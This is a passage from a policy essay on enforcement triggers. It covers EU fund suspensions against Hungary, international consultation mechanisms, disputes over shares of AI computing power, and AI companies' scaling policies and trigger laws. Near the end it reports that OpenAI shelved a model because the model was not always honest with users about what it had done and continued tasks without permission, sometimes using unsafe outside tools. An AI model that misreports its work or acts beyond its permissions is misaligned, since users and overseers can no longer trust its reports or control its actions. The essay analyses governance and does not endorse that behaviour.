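- **€10 billion from the recovery fund**, for completing a revised plan of reforms and investments that included anti-corruption measures.
- **€4.2 billion in cohesion funds** suspended under the conditionality regulation, for completing the anti-corruption steps in that plan.
- **€2.2 billion in cohesion funds** blocked over fundamental rights, for reforming the university trusts and tightening the rules on conflicts of interest.

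Hungary would also have to comply with the April ruling, and von der Leyen said "more steps will have to be taken", as Agence Europe reported.

In July Hungary joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join it. On 13 October the Council lifted the 2022 measures and restored the €4.2 billion. The government said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). In November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of the 127 conditions for the recovery money. It judged the other, a report on tax rules, only partly complete, according to The Brussels Times' *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026). If all the conditions counted equally, failing one would cost about €79 million.

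The Article 7 procedure is still open. In September, Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 against Hungary* (2026) reported that a final decision was likely in early 2027. The European People's Party, to which Tisza belongs, wants to end the procedure. But Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Socialists are demanding further reforms and that the question has become entangled in talks about who will hold the European Parliament's senior posts.

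### The July constitutional amendment

On 13 July Tisza used its two-thirds majority to amend the constitution. The amendment immediately removed President Tamás Sulyok from office and set an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges, which ended four judges' terms in September. It also restored the Constitutional Court's full powers, let the judges choose their own president, limited members of parliament to three terms and required a two-thirds majority for fewer laws.

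Some of these changes resemble what the EU had criticised under Orbán. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary for abruptly lowering the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62, forcing many of them out. Whatever its motives, a new majority that removes judges through an age limit sets a precedent for the next majority.

Supporters' best argument is that Orbán's appointees could otherwise have blocked reforms for years, as Duda did in Poland. Tisza also gave up some power, since the Constitutional Court can now review more laws and more laws will be easier for future governments to change. But parliament chose Sulyok's successor, the former judge András Baka, with 140 votes while the opposition boycotted the election. How the new office-holders treat Magyar's government will be better evidence of their independence than the text of the amendment.

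### Did the money bring about the change?

The Jacques Delors Centre argues that only the suspension of funds gave governments an incentive to respect the rule of law, and that Magyar's promise to get them released was a key part of his campaign. The €17.6 billion still blocked in April 2026 was roughly 8 percent of Hungary's annual output. Unlike most EU sanctions, the suspension gave the opposition something concrete to promise.

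The timing fits less well. Orbán won his fourth consecutive term in April 2022, eight months before the Council suspended any money. In October 2024, nearly two years after the suspension, a major pollster put his party in second place for the first time in 18 years, as Pőcze recounts. By then, Magyar, a former insider, had broken with the government over a scandal and taken over an almost unknown party. Hungary had also suffered the highest inflation in the EU and then almost no growth. Frozen funds may have contributed to the weak economy, but they were one cause among several.

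Pressure from the EU also helped Orbán. Pőcze describes how the government presented its disputes with Brussels as attacks on the nation, and even blamed Brussels for teachers' low pay. Some voters may have supported Orbán because of the sanctions, which would offset part of their effect.

The Polish case adds little to the evidence from Hungary. Both governments lost elections after the EU withheld their money, but two elections are too few to separate the effect of the money from everything else that makes voters tire of a government. Better evidence would come from surveys asking Hungarians why they changed their vote, or from comparing districts that depended on EU projects to different degrees.

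The money more likely affected what happened after the election. Magyar's government had promised many of the reforms anyway, but it had to submit its only request for recovery money by the end of September, and it passed many laws before then. Voters appear to have reversed what Article 7 had not, while the withheld money probably helped Magyar somewhat in the election and gave his government a strong reason to act quickly.

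### What the election shows about reversibility

In 2022 the European Parliament classified Hungary as an "electoral autocracy", a system that holds elections without fair competition. Pőcze, writing just before the election, described a power structure "all but guaranteeing one electoral victory after another". The government lost, despite strong evidence of unfairness that included gerrymandered districts, a largely loyal media and attempts to buy votes. A trigger that treated Hungary's elections as unwinnable would therefore have been wrong, even though the elections were unfair.

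Removing the government was quicker than undoing its work. With nine fewer seats, Tisza would have had 132, one short of two-thirds, and would have needed other parties' help to amend the constitution or change the many laws that required a two-thirds vote. Hungary would then have looked more like Poland, with a new government but its predecessor's appointees still in place. Orbán's electoral law, written to entrench his party, helped prevent this because it gives extra seats to the largest party, which was Tisza once enough voters switched.

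Hungary's April 2026 election supports treating reversibility as a matter of degree. Voters removed the government, but only after 16 years, with record turnout and a single challenger who united most of the opposition. One case is not enough to estimate how often this will happen, and it came before any government had combined such incumbent advantages with very capable AI.

A system of triggers might still have reduced the harm from delay. Orbán made several of his most important changes, including a new constitution and electoral law, within two years of the 2010 election, but the Council suspended funds only in the thirteenth year. An earlier, milder response, such as blocking new funds until independent experts had reviewed the electoral law, would have come while the courts could still act on the experts' findings.

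### Bargaining over vetoes

A member government that faces sanctions can block other decisions that the EU must take unanimously. This gave Hungary something to trade.

In late 2020 Hungary and Poland blocked the EU's seven-year budget. They relented after the other leaders promised that the Commission would not use the conditionality regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on its legality. The court upheld the regulation in February 2022, and the Commission formally notified Hungary in April, shortly after Orbán's re-election. Because of the bargain, the Commission lost more than a year in which it could have acted.

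The next two deals are harder to interpret. In December 2022, as ministers agreed to cut the suspension from 65 to 55 percent, Hungary dropped its objections to an €18 billion loan for Ukraine and a minimum tax on companies. A year later, the Commission released the €10.2 billion one day before a summit on whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. Orbán had threatened to veto the talks but left the room while the other leaders approved them. The Jacques Delors Centre mentions rumours of an exchange. The timing makes them plausible but does not prove them, since Hungary had also passed the judicial reforms that the Commission cited.

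Hungary was still using its veto as leverage in February 2026, when Orbán blocked a €90 billion loan for Ukraine over an interruption to Russian oil supplies. The EU could approve the loan only in late April, after the oil pipeline was working again (Euronews, 2026).

Suspending Hungary's vote would have ended such bargaining, but suspension also required unanimity. A more practical defence is to give the decision to a body that wants nothing else from the restrained party. Courts come closer to this than ministers or the Commission. For example, a government that is asking an AI company to build data centres would be a poor choice to certify that the company has become too powerful.

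### Who bears the cost

Students and researchers bore the consequences of the Orbán government's decision about how to run the universities. The 2022 ban barred institutions run by public interest trusts from new grants under Erasmus+, the EU's student exchange programme, and Horizon Europe, its research programme. The European Commission (2023) pointed out that the ban did not affect other Hungarian institutions or foreign students coming to Hungary. These limits reduced the harm but did not help the students who lost their exchanges.

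A failed attempt at reform prolonged the ban. In December 2024 the Commission rejected a new Hungarian law because it did not do enough to prevent conflicts of interest on the trusts' boards, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches of the principles*. In July 2026, after the change of government, Euronews reported that Hungary had already met the relevant conditions but would submit the evidence only at the end of August, as part of a larger package. Student exchanges could resume in spring 2027, more than four years after the ban began.

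The regulation tries to protect citizens by requiring a government that loses EU money to keep paying the farmers, businesses and students it owes support under EU programmes. But this relies on the sanctioned government to make up the loss, and it does not cover grants not yet awarded. A better-aimed measure would have let the Commission pay exchange grants directly to students while it withheld money from the trusts.

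### When to lift a measure

The Commission could have released Hungary's money when the government promised reforms, when parliament passed them, or when officials and courts had applied them for some time. Poland got its money largely on the basis of a plan, so requiring Hungary to pass laws first was an improvement.

Wahl cites an article by John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, who argued that the Commission had moved too fast with Poland and should release money only once the new laws are being applied. The legal adviser Gábor Spuller added that the Commission should check whether institutions are becoming independent, as well as whether violations have stopped. The Commission's July 2026 report still found few prosecutions and final judgments in high-level corruption cases.

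Waiting for such results would have risked losing the money, because corruption trials take years and the recovery fund closes at the end of 2026. Another part of the suspended cohesion money would have expired at the same time. A newly elected government that cannot deliver the money it promised may also lose support to the party that caused the problem.

The drafters could have avoided this choice by allowing payments after the fund's closing date. For instance, a country might receive half when it passes the required laws, a quarter after a year of applying them and the rest after an independent review. The new government would get most of the money early, and the Commission would keep some leverage in case the reforms stalled. Article 7 has the opposite fault of setting no date or list of conditions for closing a case, so Hungary's case has become another subject of negotiation.

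### The proposed rules for 2028 to 2034

The Commission wants to extend these conditions in the next long-term budget. It proposes a single large fund covering 14 programmes, including cohesion, farming and migration, with three ways to withhold money:

- **The Charter condition** would work like the present cohesion fund rules, with the Commission deciding alone. It would also cover farm subsidies, which are about a third of the current budget and outside the present rules.
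- **The rule-of-law condition** would resemble the conditionality regulation, with a vote by the Council, but would not require a direct link between the breach and the EU budget. The Council would have four weeks to decide.
- **National spending plans** would follow the recovery fund. The Commission could refuse to endorse a plan until it included the necessary reforms, and would pay the money set aside for those reforms only after the country carried them out.

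The second condition would cover far more kinds of breach. But when a government breaches both the Charter and the rule of law, the rule-of-law condition would take priority, so cases that the Commission can now decide alone would go to a vote. The Jacques Delors Centre recommends reconsidering that priority and using reverse majority voting, so that a suspension stands unless a qualified majority rejects it.

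The difference between the two voting rules would matter most for a large country. In 2022 Hungary, Poland and Slovakia together had only about 12 percent of the EU's population, far too little to block a decision. France, Italy, Poland and Slovakia have about 37 percent, so if all four had governments hostile to such sanctions, they could block any suspension under the Commission's proposal. Under reverse majority voting, they could block one only by persuading many other members.

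The EU must also adopt its long-term budget unanimously. Any government that expects to face these conditions can therefore demand weaker ones before they take effect, as Hungary and Poland did in 2020. The change of government in Budapest has removed the most likely objector for now, so this is a better time than most to agree on strict rules.

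## Triggers for international consultation

The EU can at least withhold money from its members. Countries that share no budget or court can usually agree only to meet.

Governments readily promise to talk because a meeting commits them to no decision and a false alarm does little harm. Under the error-cost rule, this should allow a very low threshold. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 1,000, governments should meet whenever the danger is more than about 0.1 percent likely. But if talks would prevent only 1 percent of that harm, the cutoff rises to about 9 percent.

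A government can also meet a duty to consult without consulting seriously. It can send officials who have no authority, ask for more time or change the subject, and nobody can prove bad faith. The EU's Article 7 hearings on Hungary went on for years in this way.

Three existing systems go further than a bare duty to meet:

| | Health regulations | Moscow Mechanism | Iran snapback |
|---|---|---|---|
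| Who can start it | The affected country, or the World Health Organization (WHO) on outside reports | Six states, or ten in urgent cases | Any participant in the 2015 nuclear deal |
| Threshold | Yes to two of four questions, then the judgment of the WHO's head | The states' own concern | The participant's belief that another has seriously broken the deal |
| What follows | An emergency declaration and non-binding advice | A published expert report | UN sanctions return after 30 days |
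| Who can block it | Nobody, though a country can report late | Nobody | Nine of the Security Council's 15 members, if no permanent member vetoes |

### Health emergencies

Under the International Health Regulations, a country that detects a worrying outbreak must assess whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether the disease could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, it must notify the WHO (*IHR Brief 2*) within 24 hours of its assessment. The WHO's director-general then consults a committee of experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency.

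A country can answer these questions quickly and without precise data. But governments hesitate to report when they expect trade and travel restrictions in response, according to *International Health Regulations*. The reporting office may also need permission. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the British office should seek the health ministry's sign-off even for a confirmed case of a disease that countries must always report.

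The Ebola epidemic in West Africa exposed delays at two stages. The disease began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified it until March 2014, when Guinea notified the WHO. The WHO declared an emergency four and a half months later, on 8 August, by which time countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. Internal emails made public in 2015 showed that senior officials had worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people, though nobody can say how many an earlier declaration would have saved.

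In June 2024 WHO members amended the regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies when a disease is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is very likely to do so. Negotiators also discussed an earlier, milder alert, which would have been easier to declare in the spring of 2014, but they left it out. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them. The United States had rejected them that July.

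### Experts whom the target cannot refuse

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states and normally acts only by consensus, but its Moscow Mechanism, adopted in 1991, is an exception. Benedek (2025), in *The Moscow Mechanism of the OSCE*, explains that six states can appoint experts to investigate another member's record on human rights and democracy. They should first ask the country for an explanation, but ten states can skip that step if the threat is particularly serious.

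The accused country may choose one of up to three experts. If it does not choose one within six days, the accusers' expert works alone. The report is due two weeks after the last appointment. The country then has two weeks to comment, and the OSCE's council must discuss the report. The process can therefore finish in about five weeks. Benedek, who wrote or co-wrote three of the reports, stresses that nobody can block it.

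Seventeen states used the urgent route after Belarus's disputed presidential election of August 2020. Belarus refused to cooperate, so Benedek investigated alone and recommended annulling the result. President Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power, but the report led nineteen states to back a group of human rights organisations that collects evidence for future prosecutions. The OSCE itself could do little with the findings because any joint action needs the agreement of all its members, including the country under investigation.

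This is the closest existing model for the running example, in which neighbouring states consult about collapsing electoral competition. Its main weakness is that six governments must be willing to accuse another before a mission can begin. A measured threshold would remove the need for an accusation by requiring a mission whenever the index of competition fell by the agreed amount.

### Sanctions that return by default

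The 2015 nuclear deal lifted UN sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. If a participant notified the Security Council of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally have vetoed new sanctions, but Sievers and Daws (2020) point out in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme* that a veto under this rule would have restored the old ones.

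France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the provision was due to expire. They offered Iran more time if it cooperated with nuclear inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors on 9 September, but the Europeans considered it too little.

Ten days later, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

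The approaching deadline probably helped secure Iran's partial concession. Talks without a firm deadline had achieved less. The Europeans had begun the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, but the parties extended its 15-day first stage indefinitely.

Russia argued that the Europeans had not followed the dispute procedure, and told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). The Europeans have the better reading of the resolution, which requires only that a participant give notice of what it "believes". But the rule did not name anyone to settle such disputes. In 2020 the United States had tried to use the same provision two years after leaving the deal, and almost every other Council member ignored the attempt. The 2025 case differed mainly in how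 many governments accepted that the party invoking the provision had the right to do so.

The sanctions came back by default, without the means of monitoring them. A Security Council committee that works by consensus was supposed to oversee them with help from a panel of experts. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), by June 2026 the committee had not met since its restoration, and China and Russia had blocked its reports and the eight proposed experts. Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026) reports that the two countries vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in September.

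Drafters could have avoided this by applying the same default to the experts. Sievers and Daws report that a few sanctions committees have used negative consensus, in which a decision stands unless every member rejects it.

### What governments had agreed on AI by late 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their published texts are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026)).

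The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

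On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed a broader text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

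| Step | What it obliges anyone to do | Measured threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Exchange views, with the next round due by November 2026 | None |
| US–China incident channel | Set up the channel; no published duty to use it | None |
| Shenzhen talks | Nothing in writing on guardrails or military decisions | None |
| Paris Call | Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines | None |
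| UN Secretary-General's call | Nothing, unless countries act on it | None |

These are all weak compared with the three older systems. None lets an outsider start an investigation or imposes a consequence if a government stays silent.

The incident channel would be the easiest to strengthen, because both countries already have definitions it could use. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese guidelines that sort AI incidents into four levels of severity, and a Californian law that requires developers to report some incidents within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The two governments could agree to notify each other whenever an incident reached the top Chinese level or met the Californian test, without either having to adopt the other's definition in its own law.

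Even a strong incident channel would fail to detect most cases of power becoming entrenched. A company's share of the world's computing power can grow from 15 to 40 percent without an accident. Consultation about concentration needs a regularly published figure that both sides accept. The UN scientific panel could publish one, but it has no power to demand the data.

The American government would resist giving any international body that power. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A duty to consult only partly meets this objection. Each government still makes its own decisions, but a public finding by outside experts is meant to put pressure on it.

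### A disputed share of computing power

Suppose several countries have agreed to consult if any developer uses more than 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and one of them believes a rival's leading company has passed that level.

The accuser could gather some evidence without the rival's help by combining satellite images with records of electricity use and chip sales. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier AI is relatively easy to detect because it needs huge, visible sites and chips from a very concentrated supply chain. Many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled good used in nuclear programmes has at least six manufacturers.

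Say these suggest that the company's data centres draw 4.5 gigawatts. If a standard chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts, that is enough for about 3.2 million chips. With 15 million in the world, the company's share would be 21 percent. These numbers are invented, but the rival could challenge a real estimate in the same ways:

| The rival's objection | Revised share |
|---|---|
| Each chip and its cooling really use 1.6 kilowatts | 19% |
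| The accuser missed 3 million chips elsewhere, some in its own military | 18% |
| Other customers rent a quarter of the capacity | 16% |
| All three | 12% |

The error could also be in the other direction. If newer chips did the same work with 1.2 kilowatts, the share would be 25 percent. The rival might add that the accuser wants to slow a competitor, which could be true even if the estimate were right.

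Consultation could settle much of this. The rival could show purchase records and rental contracts to experts who promised to keep them confidential. Belfield also discusses a registry of advanced chips, random audits and a way to check whether a chip is in use without seeing what it computes. But answering the objection about missing chips would require the accuser to open its own records too, and a government unwilling to do that can expect little from the talks.

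The meeting would prevent a quarrel over a false alarm with little effort. If the alarm proved correct, the rival might agree to announce large new data centres in advance or to guarantee foreign customers a way to leave. It would be unlikely to break up its own leading company, especially one that gave it influence abroad.

The rival could also stall while the company's share grew. The agreement should therefore adopt the Moscow Mechanism's deadlines and let the experts publish an estimate from outside evidence if the rival does not open its records within, say, 60 days. The experts should be appointed and funded before any dispute begins.

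The countries also need to agree on a response in case the talks fail. Belfield proposes letting only countries with approved AI regulation import the most advanced chips. A similar penalty could work against a country that buys its chips abroad, but it would be much harder to use against the United States, whose companies design most of these chips. A response that needs no help from the rival is more dependable. Each country could agree beforehand to stop signing exclusive government contracts with the company and to start paying for a second supplier.

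## If-then commitments by AI companies and proposed AI trigger laws

The main international agreements on AI contain no measured thresholds, but AI companies have been writing thresholds for themselves since 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy that September, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic tests its own models, decides whether they have crossed a threshold and carries out the response, and it can also rewrite the rule.

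### The policy from 2023 to 2025

The first version paired dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic would pause a model's development and release if it could not put the next level in place before the model needed it. Anthropic (2026) explains that the company defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

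Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, let it lower its safeguards if a rival was passing, or about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to press the US government to regulate. In a close race, the 2024 condition is far easier to meet than the 2023 one.

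The 2024 version also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. Anthropic would instead argue from all its evidence that a model was still far enough from the threshold. It reasonably explained that its best tests changed too often to be set in advance. In the same update, Anthropic admitted some small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests it had not used basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability.

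The most important response came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the level 3 safeguards for its newest model. These included classifiers that screen requests and answers for weapons-related content, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold and acted as a precaution. It credits the policy with pushing it to build these defences. Earlier that month, however, it had amended the policy so that level 3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users, not from the few employees able to steal a model. That may be correct, but Anthropic was able to loosen its own requirement shortly before it had to meet it, which a bank cannot do with its capital requirement.

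### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the pause commitment. Anthropic gave three main reasons.

The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were unclear, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

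Rivals were not bound, and Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in the current text that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Some safeguards were also more than any one company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND describes a security level meant to stop the most capable state hackers and considers it "currently not possible" to reach without help from the national security community.

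Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also point out that Anthropic had a reason not to declare a high threshold reached, because doing so would have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. The White House budget office had the same kind of reason to forecast small deficits under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings.

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, led the rewrite. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he expects some people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He correctly points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but Williams and Freund note that many people took the pause to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

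Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They worry mainly that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. By pausing, the company would have shown the world that it thought the danger was serious, whereas a report in which it admits the danger and defends the release will not attract as much attention. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

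Supporters of the new version had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep. The existing safeguards stayed in place, and the new version added a public list of safety goals and regular risk reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company.

The argument from honesty is good but limited. Anthropic rewrote the policy before the promise came due, so nobody will find out whether it would have kept it. The company did carry out another response that it could manage, but it withdrew this one, which it thought it could not.

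### The version in force

Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December 2026, still lists version 3.4 as current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and keeps two commitments to delay, both limited to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
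- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies. The second commitment is also weak because, if every company adopted it, they could all comply without any of them strengthening its safeguards, since each would be waiting for the others. To avoid this, one company would have to act first, or an outside body would have to get them all to act together.

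The threshold has been hard to define, and Anthropic has revised it twice since February. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation and in a way likely to lead to more acceleration. Twice the normal rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 81.

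METR, a non-profit evaluator, checked Anthropic's August 2026 risk report against confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. In the example above, that would multiply the scale of training by about 76, compared with 81 for a factor of 2, a difference that nobody can measure reliably. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

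On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to its investor prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement. The company based the finding on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones. A forecast gives more lead time than a lagging indicator such as bank capital, but outsiders can't check this one because Anthropic redacted some of the forecasts.

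Anthropic made the declaration less than nine months after easing the required response, which fits the argument that companies are less likely to be honest when the response is burdensome. The prospectus may also have contributed, since American law makes companies liable for misleading investors. The response is milder than a pause. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, test its models' alignment systematically and publish the results for outside review. When it announced the finding, it was still "evaluating the implications".

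Another loophole is that several duties, including the two commitments to delay, apply only to a highly capable *model*. A day before the amendment, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, so it is unclear whether the declaration brings those duties into effect.

### A release that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, and in 2026 it delayed one model and shelved another. In August it paused parts of the work on the delayed model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the model's hacking ability. This was perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model for that reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit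 unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI added safety tests and released the model in early September, but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks unaided but worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet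 the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

This is good evidence that a company can hold back a finished, more capable product for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that triggers work. OpenAI had a standard but no published number that obliged it to cancel, so the decision looks more like good judgment than a rule taking effect. The cancellation was also bearable. OpenAI could keep selling the previous model, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) notes that it released the next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A pause of unknown length while rivals caught up would have been much harder to accept.

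### Limits measured by perplexity

One way to deal with rivals is to have all developers accept limits. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time.

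OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. The measure is attractive for a trigger because it is a single number, takes little compute to calculate, and can be tracked while the model is still in training.

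Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

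Even an honest comparison can mislead, because different models cut the same text into different tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, 1 in 2^60, but one cuts it into 20 tokens and the other into 25. The first has a perplexity of 2^(60/20), or 8, and the second 2^(60/25), or about 5.3, although they predict the passage equally well. Calculating perplexity per character would solve this, but the developers would still have to agree on the text, keep it out of the training data and let someone else run the test.

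Kaplan works for a competitor, but the objections are sound. They are reasons not to rely on perplexity alone. A rule could also require a response when a model crosses a threshold on tests of hacking, research or long tasks. The proposal's lack of an independent certifier is a larger gap. If each developer judged its own safeguards, the agreement would extend the main weakness of the Responsible Scaling Policy to more companies.

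### Antitrust limits on joint triggers

An agreement between competitors to hold back their products may also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially strict with competitors who agree to restrict output, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

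Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. A society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, saying that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, rejecting the argument that competition itself was too dangerous.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Similar public statements don't normally amount to an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need better evidence. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep their clients out of talks with competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust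 waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce inquiry, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Their caution makes sense, because a trigger might need to restrain concentration among the same companies that are asking for room to cooperate. Leading developers could agree on safeguards so expensive that no newcomer could afford them. An antitrust waiver could cover shared tests and information about safeguards, exclude prices and release dates, and require a government observer. Companies face less legal risk if they ask for a law, since antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying and a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals.

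In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include outside evaluators working inside AI companies, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control of the industry's overall pace. Such a speed limit would be a trigger in public law, though Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### What existing laws make enforceable

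The laws already passed mostly require companies to write safety policies and follow them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Published July 2025; the Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it | Much the same | Set risk limits, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
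| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

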